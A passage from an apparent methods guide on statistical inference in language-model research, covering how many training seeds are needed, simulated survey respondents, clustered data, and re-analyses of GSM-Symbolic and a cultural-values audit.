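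All-or-nothing outcomes make this worse. In a related experiment, most runs ended with a memory that was either mostly true or almost entirely false, so three seeds could only give a model a failure rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The five models' rates ranged from 0% to 100% with three seeds, but from 68% to 100% with 44. Chen and colleagues calculated that detecting a 40-point difference between two models' failure rates takes 24 seeds per model, and a 20-point difference takes 98. Anyone studying whether a training method sometimes makes a model collapse needs a similar number of seeds.

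Comparisons made within each seed need fewer seeds. When Chen and colleagues compared two treatments on the same topics, the design effect was 1.1 to 1.5, compared with about 3.6 for an average failure rate. Trainers can get a similar benefit by starting both conditions from the same partly trained model, or by using the same dataset with and without the change being tested. Giving two runs the same seed number may not be enough, because different training data can quickly make them diverge.

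### When training is too expensive to repeat

Researchers have trained language models repeatedly to study the effect of the random seed since at least MultiBERTs (2021), a set of reproductions of BERT, an early language model, each trained from a different seed. For *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released models in eight sizes to help others study how training works, but trained only one copy of each. They estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars, and thought they could achieve more by spending their budget on a wider range of models.

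Requiring researchers to train every model five times would leave large models almost unstudied, or studied only by the richest companies, which is a good argument for publishing single runs. A single run can also prove that something is possible, and other teams can later combine it with their own runs.

If a team trains only one model and has no other evidence about how much results vary between runs, it can draw conclusions only about that model and not about the training method, however small the p-value. This is true even when training more models is expensive.

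Repeating the training of only the small models is a partial solution. Training one model of each of the eight Pythia sizes took about 136,000 GPU-hours, more than half of them for the largest. Training 25 models of each of the three smallest sizes would have taken about 102,000 GPU-hours. This would show how much small models vary between training runs, although larger ones might vary more or less.

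Researchers can also repeat only the end of training. Biderman and colleagues took models that had completed 93% of their training and trained them on the same remaining data in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. Each altered model shared its earlier training with the original, so they could attribute differences between the two to the pronouns much more confidently. Gender-stereotyped answers became less common at all four model sizes. This agreement is some evidence that the result wasn't luck, but with four pairs, a two-sided test that uses only the direction of each change can't give a p-value below 0.125, and all four pairs were trained on data in the same order.

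A third approach is to train many models under different conditions and check whether they follow a common pattern. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) removed part of the training signal for a particular skill, such as naming capital cities, and measured how far the model fell behind. Many of their experiments had one run per setting, but the settings covered several model sizes and amounts of removed data. Chance differences between runs would tend to scatter the results around the pattern, so a close fit across many separately trained models is evidence that those differences are small. In one analysis, they fitted 312 runs that branched from only 27 source models, and rightly accounted for the similarity between runs from the same source.

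Marosi and Antal trained their 7-billion-parameter models with two seeds. The predicted effects of removing data on capitals differed from the measured effects by 0.14 on the log-odds scale, while the two seeds differed by 0.31. The predictions could be that accurate because each used other models from the same seed. Two results 0.31 apart estimate the average effect over all seeds with a margin of error of about 2, because the multiplier for two models is 12.7.

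## Simulated respondents and synthetic data added to real data

Some researchers use a model's answers in place of people's. A team that wants to know what voters think of a tax might write a few thousand personas and have the model answer as each one. The team's claim is about people, so the independent unit is a person, but the data include no answers from people. Extra simulated answers make the estimate of the model's average more precise, but they don't reduce the gap between that average and the human one.

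*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a school that wants to know what share of its students can answer a new test question. The true share is 40%, but simulated students get it right 60% of the time. With the usual formula, ten simulated answers would typically give a 95% interval from 30% to 90%, which includes the true share. A hundred would give 50% to 70%, and a thousand 57% to 63%, both of which exclude it.

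Clustered standard errors can't fix this, because all the answers come from one model and share its error. Comparing the answers with one another doesn't reveal that error, which we can measure only by comparing them with human answers.

### Choosing how many answers to simulate

A small sample of simulated responses gives an interval wide enough to include the truth despite the gap between simulated and human answers, but if the sample is too small, the interval is too wide to be useful. Huang and colleagues use questions that people have already answered to look for the largest number of simulated responses that still gives a wide enough interval.

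1. Collect calibration questions that resemble the new one and have known human answers.
2. Simulate many answers to each, with the same model and prompting method as for the new question.
3. For each possible sample size k, build an interval from the first k simulated answers to each question. Multiply the variance in the formula by a factor C, which was 2 in the experiments. Without this widening, the usual interval can miss the truth too often at every sample size.
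4. Count how many of the questions have a human average outside the interval.
5. Choose the largest k for which this share is at most 2.5%, both at k and at every smaller size.
6. Simulate k answers to the new question and report the widened interval.

The limit in step 5 is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human averages are also estimates. When an interval misses the true value, the human average can still fall inside it by chance, so up to about half of the misses may go unnoticed.

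Dividing k by C gives the number of real people whose answers would be as informative as the model's. Huang and colleagues compare the model to a call centre with a fixed staff of real people, where each query goes to one of them at random. Unlimited calls would reveal the staff's average opinion but nothing more about the public.

They tested eight models on 385 opinion questions, each answered by at least 400 Americans, and 412 mathematics questions, each answered by at least 100 students. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were as informative as answers from about 58 people, the most of any model, so a researcher using it should have stopped at about 116 simulated answers. On the mathematics questions, every model's answers were only as informative as answers from about 20 students or fewer.

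On new questions, intervals based on the chosen sizes missed about as often as intended or less. The formal guarantee is weaker, at only about 86% coverage for a nominal 95% interval with the 231 opinion questions used for calibration. It also applies to an average over similar questions, so coverage on a particular question could be much worse.

Unlike Huang and colleagues, Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, recommend simulating as many answers as possible. Huang and colleagues keep some sampling noise in the interval to cover the gap between the human and model averages, whereas Tan and Zrnic estimate the gap from past questions and add it separately. Suppose the human average was between 5 and 25 points below the model's on nearly all past questions. If the model's average on a new question is 60%, the interval runs from 35% to 55%,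 so it need not be centred on the model's answer.

This approach needs past questions that are interchangeable with the new one, and at least 39 of them for a 95% interval. Tan and Zrnic tried it on Americans' ratings of social and political groups, with 33 past tasks and a target of 85%. Their intervals reached the target, while intervals that treated the simulated answers as real were too narrow and missed the human averages.

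### What current models are worth

Newer models are not worth many more respondents than GPT-4o is. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. By their definition, a model is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. The model in the school example, which is wrong by 20 points, would be worth six students on that question.

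On 961 questions from older surveys, the models' answers were as informative as those of 6 to 23 people. This rose to between 7 and 49 people on 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, probably because most of those polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. These figures are averages, and the models did very badly on some questions. A tenth of the older questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

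Using several models barely helps. On the older surveys, the sixteen models' individual values added up to 207 people, but the best combination of all sixteen was worth only 25. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Simulating sixteen personas was also not consistently better than asking the model directly for the percentages.

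A model can improve a small survey if its answers get the right weight. Bang and colleagues show that if a model's average is as accurate as the average of r real people, adding it to n real respondents gives an estimate as good as a survey of n + r people, provided the model's average is weighted as r people. With 100 respondents and a model as accurate as 25 people, the result is as good as a survey of 125. If the researcher instead adds 1,000 simulated answers and counts each as a person, the model's error dominates. The dataset then has 1,100 rows, but the estimate works out to be only as good as a survey of about 30 people, which is worse than using the 100 real respondents alone.

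The benefit is also smaller in larger surveys. Adding 25 people's worth of information to a survey of 1,000 reduces the standard error by about 1%.

Giving a model real answers to other questions can help more than adding more models. On questions from a weekly American poll, the best model alone was as informative as 31 people, and combining it with twelve others raised this to 33. When its prompt included the real results for half of the poll's questions, it was as informative as about 50 people on the other half.

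### Choosing the weight as well as the number

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference*, let researchers choose both the number of simulated answers, k, and the weight of each one, λ. A real answer has a weight of 1, so the estimate is

(n × real average + λ × k × simulated average) / (n + λ × k)

The method again learns from past questions, which must have many real answers.

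1. For each past question, take n real answers to stand for a small survey, and use the rest to build a reference interval for the human average.
2. For each weight, combine the n real answers with k simulated ones and calculate an interval.
3. Find the largest k at which this interval contains the whole reference interval for nearly all the questions. For a 90% interval, Huang and Wang required 95% of questions. Every smaller k must pass too, and k may not increase as the weight increases.
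4. Choose any combination within these limits, such as the one with the narrowest average interval.

They tested this on 235 questions from the World Values Survey, which has tens of thousands of respondents in 64 countries. GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini supplied up to 200 answers per question, and the small surveys had 10, 30 or 50 people. The 90% intervals contained the human average more than 90% of the time at every weight tested. Except at the lowest weights, the intervals were 42% to 53% narrower than those from 10 or 30 real answers alone, and 34% to 44% narrower than those from 50. GPT-4o could contribute all 200 answers at weights up to about 0.2, where together they counted for up to 40 people.

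The savings look larger than most researchers would get, because the comparison used a very cautious interval. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the study's scale from −1 to 1. With ten people, the cautious interval covers the entire scale. With 50, the cautious 90% interval extends 0.54 either side of the average, compared with 0.12 for an ordinary 90% t-interval. Cutting 0.54 by 44% leaves 0.30, still much wider than the t-interval. By Bang and colleagues' rule, adding a model worth 20 people to a survey of 50 would narrow an ordinary interval by about 15%.

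### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which evalstats uses to correct a judge model's scores, can also correct simulated survey answers. Some people from the population answer the question. The model then predicts the answers of those people and of many others from characteristics known for everyone, such as age and region. The estimate is

model's average over everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among those who answered

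If the model overestimates support by 20 points, the second term is about −20 and cancels the error. A bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The method needs real answers to the question under study, whereas the calibration methods above can use answers to past questions. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) explains that the correction is secure when the people who answer are a probability sample, meaning they were drawn at random with known chances of selection. With volunteers, the researcher must also make assumptions about who chose to take part. The correction should not reuse answers that were used to write the prompt or train the model.

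The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With unlimited predictions and the best weighting, the effective sample size is multiplied by 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and real answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) measured this correlation for 14,000 simulated respondents built from the profiles of real people in the European Social Survey. It was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. At these correlations, adding predictions to data from 200 real respondents would give an effective sample size of about 215.

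The gains in practice have been similarly modest. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found that simulation alone produced a bias of 24% to 86%. Correcting it with human answers reduced the bias to below 5% and raised the effective sample size by at most 14%. Hou and Wang note that in the same study, giving the predictions full weight made the estimates less precise than using human answers alone. This is expected when the model is weak. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.28 with real answers and are equally spread out, full weight increases the variance of the estimate by 44%.

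van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, extend the approach to experiments and provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and predictions.

### Simulated answers vary too little

In 2024, Bisbee and co-authors compared simulated answers with those in the American National Election Studies. According to later reviews, including Hou and Wang's, some simulated averages were close to the human ones, but the simulated answers varied less and gave different results for subgroups and in regressions.

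Later models have the same problem. Suchecki and Florès suggest that this is because a model tends to give the answer typical of a profile, while real people with the same profile disagree. Across 15 attitude questions, profiles explained 19% of the variance in people's answers. On the same scale, profiles produced 2.4 times as much variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 3.2 times as much in Gemini's. Asking the models again restored little of the missing disagreement, since repeated answers varied only 12% as much as the human differences that profiles left unexplained.

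When simulated answers vary too little, standardised effects are too large and the samples planned from them are too small. The results for GPT-5-mini imply a total variance about 64% of the human variance, so a power calculation based on it would give a sample with about 36% fewer people than needed. Repeating a single persona is far worse, because its answers have only about a tenth of the human variance.

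Simulated effects are also often too large. Hou and Wang reanalysed two public collections of results and found that GPT-4's estimate was larger in magnitude than the human one in 68% of scenario-based replications and 53% of survey experiments. If a simulated effect is twice the true one, a study designed using it for 80% power will have a quarter of the people it needs and about 29% power.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) treats low variance as an advantage. In one of its examples, the model's answers vary less than people's, which reduces the number of answers the formula requires. The smaller number is reasonable for estimating the model's average, but the lower variance comes from missing human disagreement and provides no extra information about people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models, accepts simulated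 pilots for predicting the direction of an effect but recommends a simple statistical model for power calculations.

### How analysts' choices change the result

Anyone who simulates respondents has to choose a model, a temperature, the details in each persona and how to present the questions. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* measures how much these choices matter. Its first study simulated 85 real people who had completed two questionnaires, one about belief in a just world and one about feelings towards Black and white Americans. The real people's two scores had a correlation of 0.26.

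The study tested 252 combinations of reasonable choices, and the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With 85 respondents, both extremes are statistically significant, so two researchers could have published opposite findings. The most accurate combination, which used a temperature of 1, gave a correlation of 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave zero. The combinations with a temperature of zero covered the same range as the full set, so random sampling is not the main reason for the spread.

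The human correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When the study split the 85 people in two, the correlation in one half predicted the correlation in the other about as badly as a typical simulation did. Some of the apparent error therefore comes from the small human sample, but that doesn't explain why the simulations disagree so much with one another.

The second study repeated a well-known analysis by Argyle and colleagues, which compared the associations between survey answers in human and simulated data. The correlation between the human and simulated associations was 0.72 in the original analysis and ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across the second study's 53 usable combinations of choices.

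Researchers can limit this problem by fixing the purpose and the measure of success in advance, reporting the results of all reasonable combinations, and choosing a combination on one set of human data before testing it on another. The last step requires a large enough sample. In the first study, the combination that came within 0.003 of the correlation in one half of the sample was off by 0.38 in the other half. In the second study, which used 500 people, the best combination's match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

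### Good forecasts of average effects

The strongest evidence for simulated respondents comes from survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and GPT-4's predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

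The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects from the 70 experiments. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply recalling results. In 15 other very large studies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The model's forecasts can help a researcher decide which of twenty messages to test on people.

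Doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted effect sizes are right. The published study found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. Forecasts may also be less reliable for more complex results. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and co-authors used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

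Even a very accurate model provides only one forecast per experiment, however many participants it simulates. If true effects vary across experiments with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a correlation of 0.85 leaves a typical error of about 2.6 points after correcting for the overestimation. The true error is a little smaller because some of this is noise in the human results. A 95% interval for a new effect should therefore extend about 5 points either side of the forecast. The usual formula would give a margin of only 1.4 points with 10,000 simulated people in each condition and a yes-or-no outcome near 50%.

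## Checking a finished analysis, and what re-analyses have found

Readers can often tell from a published paper whether its authors counted the wrong thing. If the authors also released the individual answers, readers can measure how much the mistake affects the results.

### Checks that need only the paper

The reader starts by identifying the claim and its independent unit, then counts how many of those units the study has. The number may be in the methods section or an appendix rather than the abstract. A study with 40,000 answers may have only 20 scenarios, and those may come from four templates.

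Papers often print degrees of freedom beside a test result. A naive test of the eight security scenarios would give t(7998) = 4.48, where 7,998 is the number of answers minus two. The correct number of degrees of freedom for eight paired scenarios is 7. Degrees of freedom far above the number of independent units usually mean that the test treated each answer as independent. But some software prints the number of answers even when the standard errors are correctly clustered, and a chi-squared test's degrees of freedom depend on the number of categories, not the amount of data.

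A very small p-value from a few items is believable only if the effect is nearly the same in every item. In a paired t-test, t equals the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, times the square root of the number of items. For eight scenarios to give a p-value of 0.000007, the average change would have to be 4.2 times the standard deviation. In the security test it was 0.4 times the standard deviation. Readers can make this comparison whenever a paper lists its results by item.

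### Fake labels

A researcher can check the planned test by running it on data with no treatment effect. If each scenario appears in only one condition, the researcher takes the answers from a single condition, randomly labels half of the scenarios "treatment" and the rest "control", and runs the test. About 5% of such tests should be significant at the usual threshold. In the earlier example with 25 scenarios per condition and 20 samples per scenario, a naive test would be significant about 45% of the time.

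The fake labels must go to whole clusters, because labelling individual answers at random would spread each scenario evenly over both fake conditions and make even a badly wrong test seem to work.

If each scenario appears in both conditions, the researcher swaps the two labels in randomly chosen scenarios, as in the earlier permutation test. Over the 256 possible patterns of swaps in the security test, the naive test is significant in 168, or 66%, and the paired t-test in none. A correct test should be significant in about 5%, so the t-test is somewhat conservative with these eight values. If the real effect is large, the researcher should first subtract the average effect from each scenario's difference between conditions.

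Splitting each scenario's repeated answers into two fake conditions would not reveal the problem. The fake treatment would have no effect in any scenario, whereas a real treatment can raise refusals in some scenarios and lower them in others.

Fake labels should also follow the rule that assigned the real ones. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) calls permutation tests that do this "randomization inference". An AI agent chose randomization inference for 40 of 45 papers about an experiment in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had assigned stocks to a treatment. It nearly always chose the wild cluster bootstrap for papers about laws that states adopted at different times, because there was no such assignment to imitate.

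A few hundred repetitions give only a rough estimate of a test's false-positive rate. *Before the Pandemic and Generative AI* (2026), a study of college students' performance, shuffled the grades 200 times. Its bootstrap test was significant in 3.5% to 7.5% of the shuffles, depending on the comparison, and a clustered t-test in 4.5% to 9.5%. A test with a true false-positive rate of 5% would usually be significant in 2% to 8% of 200 shuffles. The bootstrap results are consistent with that rate, but the 9.5% suggests that the t-test was somewhat too lenient for at least one comparison.

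### Leaving data out

Dropping one cluster at a time shows whether a result depends on a single item. Without the security scenario in which refusals fell by 30 points, the average fall shrinks from 5 points to 1.4, and even the naive test is no longer significant. Without the scenario in which refusals rose by 10 points, it grows to 7.1. The researcher should report this range but keep all the scenarios, since dropping the inconvenient ones would bias the result.

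Another check is to keep one randomly chosen answer per cluster and run the ordinary test on those answers. This removes the clustering without statistical modelling, so it works even for complicated analyses, but it discards a lot of information. With 25 scenarios per condition and a refusal rate near 50%, one answer per scenario can reveal only differences of about 28 percentage points or more, so losing significance doesn't prove that the original result was false. Averaging within clusters gives a better final test. If the check is repeated with different random answers, the typical result is the most informative, because the draws all come from the same scenarios and aren't new evidence.

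### Tokens from the same response

The problem can be extreme in research on a model's internals. For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which it updates at every layer. Researchers often train a simple classifier on these numbers to find out what information they contain.

Tokens from one response evidently have a lot in common. In one demonstration, a small model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, answered 50 multiple-choice questions, producing more than 10,000 tokens. A logistic regression trained on four-fifths of the tokens identified which of the 50 responses each remaining token came from with over 90% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing. A random forest reached 65%.

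Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to predict from the residual stream whether an answer will be wrong. If tokens from the same response appear in both the training and test data, the classifier can learn to identify the 50 responses and memorise which were wrong. A classifier that identified the response for 90% of the tokens and guessed on the rest would be about 95% accurate, even if it had found no general sign of error.

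To check whether the classifier is only recognising individual responses, the researcher could label whole responses "right" or "wrong" at random and train it again. Accuracy far above 50% would show that it was recognising responses. The remedy is to keep all the tokens of a response together, either in the training data or in the test data. Even then, the 10,000 tokens in the test come from only 50 independent responses.

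Pooled correlations can mislead in the same way. Suppose a study measures two things about every pair of sentences in 20 responses, with 10,000 pairs per response. The two measures are positively correlated in 11 responses and negatively in the other nine. Twenty coin flips would split at least this unevenly about 82% of the time, so the p-value is 0.82. Pooling all the pairs turns the split into something like 110,000 data points against 90,000, more than 40 standard errors from even.

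Calculating one correlation per response and then testing the 20 correlations avoids this problem. In the real study behind the example, 18 of the 20 were positive. A test that uses only their signs gives a p-value of 0.0004, which is strong evidence from 20 units.

### GSM-Symbolic: 100 questions and 5,000 variants

It can be hard to judge a result after the fact, and a well-known claim about language models is an example. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times, which gave 50 complete sets of 100 questions, or 5,000 variants. They compared 25 models' scores on the variants with the same models' scores on the original questions.

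Most models did worse on the variants. The original score was often more than one standard deviation from the average of the 50 sets, usually above it. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported this pattern for 21 of the 25 models. They suggested, as one explanation, that the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

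They did not test whether the difference was significant. A typical set of questions would fall more than one standard deviation from the average, in one direction or the other, about a third of the time, so exceeding that threshold is weak evidence of a real difference. The 5,000 variants also make the comparison look more precise than it is. They measure performance on the templates very accurately, but the other side of the comparison is 100 questions that each model answered once, so adding more variants would hardly help.

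The first re-analysis, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2024) by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, came within weeks of the preprint. It applied a standard test to each model's published scores. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. The test was too strict because, without results for individual questions, it could not pair each original with its variants.

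The published scores may also contain an error. The base model Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version both average 25.6% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 3.25 points. Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version also match each other on both measures. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so someone probably entered one model's results twice. Gemma-7b was one of the three models with a significant fall, and Llama-3-8B was the one with a significant rise.

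Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again. Gemma-7b fell by 0.3 points instead of the published 24.4, and Llama-3-8B fell by 7.6 instead of rising by 13.6. (Other scores changed too, perhaps because the models' files had been updated.)

Their mixed model had a random intercept for each template but no random slope, so a test based on it alone would tend to produce too many false positives. Their reviewers prompted them to switch to a bootstrap that resamples whole templates, which avoids the problem. The two methods disagreed in 14 of 132 tests, and in 11 of those only the original method found a significant effect.

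With the bootstrap, eight of the 20 models showed a significant fall and none showed a significant rise. But testing 20 models at the 5% level produces one false positive on average, even if nothing has changed. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. Only phi-2's fall remained significant afterwards.

| Model | Original questions | Variants | p-value | p-value after correction |
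|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.432 |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.443 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.588 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.588 |

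In the same data, 15 of the 20 models would pass the original one-standard-deviation test.

### Does the re-analysis show that scores didn't fall?

Długosz and colleagues conclude that the fall is much less common than the original paper implied. That doesn't follow from the number of significant results, because the test could easily miss a real fall.

The p-values imply a standard error of about 3.4 points for a typical model, so the true fall would have to be about 9.5 points for the test to have 80% power, before any correction for testing 20 models. The average fall was 5.3 points. If every model's true fall were that size, the test would detect it about a third of the time, and about seven of the 20 models would show a significant change, compared with the eight that did.

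For nine of the 12 models without a significant change, the 95% confidence interval includes a halving of the odds of a correct answer, which supports the same interpretation.

The 20 models together give clearer evidence of a fall, since 19 of them scored lower on the variants. If their results were independent, a split that lopsided would have a p-value of about 0.00004. But all 20 answered the same 100 original questions, so if those questions happened to contain easy numbers, every model would have benefited. The models also come from only four developers, and several are versions of one another.

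The strength of the joint evidence depends on how closely the models' luck on the original questions was correlated. The table shows the average fall of 5.3 points under different assumptions about this correlation.

| Correlation between models | Standard error of the average fall | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 points | below 0.00000001 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.007 |
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.12 |

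A better test would avoid the assumption. For each of the 100 questions, a researcher could calculate the fall from the original to its variants and average it over the 20 models, then test the 100 averages. Neither re-analysis reports this test.

Ivanova and colleagues tried to solve the problem by choosing seven less closely related models. They found a p-value for the difference between the originals and the variants of 0.047 with the largest model in each family and 0.078 with the smallest. Choosing models this way reduces the dependence due to shared training, but the seven models still answered the same questions, so these p-values may also be too small.

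These models probably did somewhat worse on the variants on average, but the data can't show this for most models individually.

### Larger numbers

A real fall would not by itself show that the models couldn't reason, because the variants may have contained harder sums. One original question is about a boy with 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. Its template allows 100 to 500 toys in total and 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so it can't reproduce the original question.

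Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they had deliberately chosen ranges close to those in GSM8K, and that the models' arithmetic remained accurate within them. Długosz and colleagues extracted the whole numbers from both sets of questions and found that those in the variants were larger. The largest gap between the two distributions is 12 percentage points.

The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for this shift, but the test treats every number as a separate observation even though the numbers come from only 100 templates. This pseudoreplication doesn't weaken the argument here, because the claim is about these particular questions and anyone can count the numbers in them.

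Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much the toy question's larger numbers might affect accuracy. They measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition, then calculated the chance of getting all three sums in the question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, that chance was 86.6% with numbers like the original's and 82.1% with the template's. The 4.5-point gap is close to the model's published fall of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. Both estimates come from a single template, so they don't show how much larger numbers affected results across the benchmark.

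When Długosz and colleagues added the size of the numbers to their statistical model, four of the eight significant falls lost significance. The odds ratio in the next table is the odds of a correct answer on a variant divided by the odds on the original, so 1 means no difference.

| Model | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after allowing for number size | p-value before | p-value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
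| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.013 | 0.239 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.025 | 0.207 |
| gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.043 | 0.133 |
| gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.030 | 0.081 |

When a result loses significance, the explanation can look more complete than it is. For gemma-2b, the odds ratio barely changed, and the p-value crossed the threshold mainly because it was already close. On the log-odds scale, larger numbers seem to account for about half of the fall in Phi-3.5-mini and much less in gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it. For the other four models, the odds ratio hardly changed or stayed far below 1.

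The clearest evidence about arithmetic comes from phi-2. When Długosz and colleagues had it write a short program and let a computer do the sums, its fall of 20 points became a rise of 4 with one prompt and a fall of 2 with another. A change that large is hard to attribute to chance. None of the eight models showed a significant fall with the second prompt. But some of the smaller falls would probably have shrunk in any new test, because the researchers had selected these models for their significant falls.

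In the original paper, when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names in the questions, five of the six models they plotted scored slightly higher than on the original questions. Changing the numbers lowered most of the models' scores. If the models had merely memorised the exact wording, new names should have lowered their scores too.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested models on questions with an added clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Scores fell by between 17.5 and 65.7 points, and when Ivanova and colleagues re-analysed the results, they found the drop significant for every model.

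However, a significance test doesn't measure whether the questions are fair. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested 2026 frontier models on questions of this kind and found that scores fell far less when it excluded questions whose extra information might reasonably affect the answer. The older result is therefore weak evidence of what current models can do.

### An audit with 840 answers and ten dilemmas

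Many findings survive a correction, though they sometimes become much less certain. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether AI models give individualist advice to people from societies that put more weight on family and community. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. Two judge models rated each answer from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the country's own values, based on the World Values Survey.

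On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. A test that treated the 840 answers as independent gave a t-statistic of 15.65. An appendix, which gives the number of answers as 837, uses mixed models to correct for clustering and reports an intraclass correlation of 0.27 for dilemmas and 0.19 for countries. For Claude, the test statistic fell from 10.80 to between 3.86 and 6.81, depending on how the mixed model grouped the answers, but it remained significant in every case.

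The appendix then wrongly describes the original t-test as conservative, on the grounds that inflated degrees of freedom make a significant result harder to reach. They make it easier, as the fall in Claude's test statistic shows.

The correction is also incomplete. One mixed model allowed for dilemmas, another for countries and a third for combinations of the two, but none included separate effects for dilemmas and countries together. The approximation used earlier for the AMEL study allows for both:

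effective sample size ≈ 1 / (0.27/10 + 0.19/10 + 0.54/840) ≈ 21

The data contain about as much information as 21 independent answers, which gives an overall t-statistic of roughly 2.5. With nine degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.035. If the claim covers only these ten countries, the t-statistic is about 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.01. The main result is statistically significant at the 5% level in both cases, but the evidence for it is only moderate.

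The average gap of 0.76 points also depends heavily on three dilemmas about marriage, where the gaps were 1.85, 1.78 and 1.44. Without them, the average falls to about 0.36. On the dilemma about whether to challenge a manager, the models' answers were slightly less individualist than the survey scores.

The country scores raise a more serious doubt than clustering does. On the survey question about authority, China scores exactly 1.00 and Mexico exactly 5.00. Jeripity Venkata describes such scores as national averages at the ends of the response scale, but that would require everyone in the country to choose the same extreme answer. The calculation more likely stretched the differences between countries to fill the scale. In that case, a gap of zero wouldn't mean that the advice matched local values, and even a correctly calculated p-value would be hard to interpret.

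### Strong effects and weak ones

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study of political wording held up better, with 38 of its 40 effects staying significant after clustering by topic. The two that didn't were among the smallest effects of changing a question's political assumptions. They were shifts of 0.37 points for Command A and 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on a five-point scale, compared with an average of 1.14 for this kind of change.

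The same was true when models were told about the user. A stated political ideology explained between 10% and 37% of the variation in each model's answers that remained after allowing for the other factors, and no other characteristic explained more than 2%. All the effects that lost significance under two-way clustering were among these other characteristics. Some of these small effects may be real, but the study can't distinguish them from chance differences between the questions and profiles it used.

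*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reported a similar check. It had clustered its standard errors by task from the start, but it had only 22 tasks. A wild cluster bootstrap raised the p-value of the main result from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which left the conclusion unchanged.

*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) studied conversations between models. For one comparison, a cluster bootstrap that resampled whole pairings of models gave intervals about 1.5 times as wide as treating each conversation as independent. The comparison had only five distinct pairings, too few for this method to be reliable, so the true uncertainty is probably even larger.

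### How common is the error?

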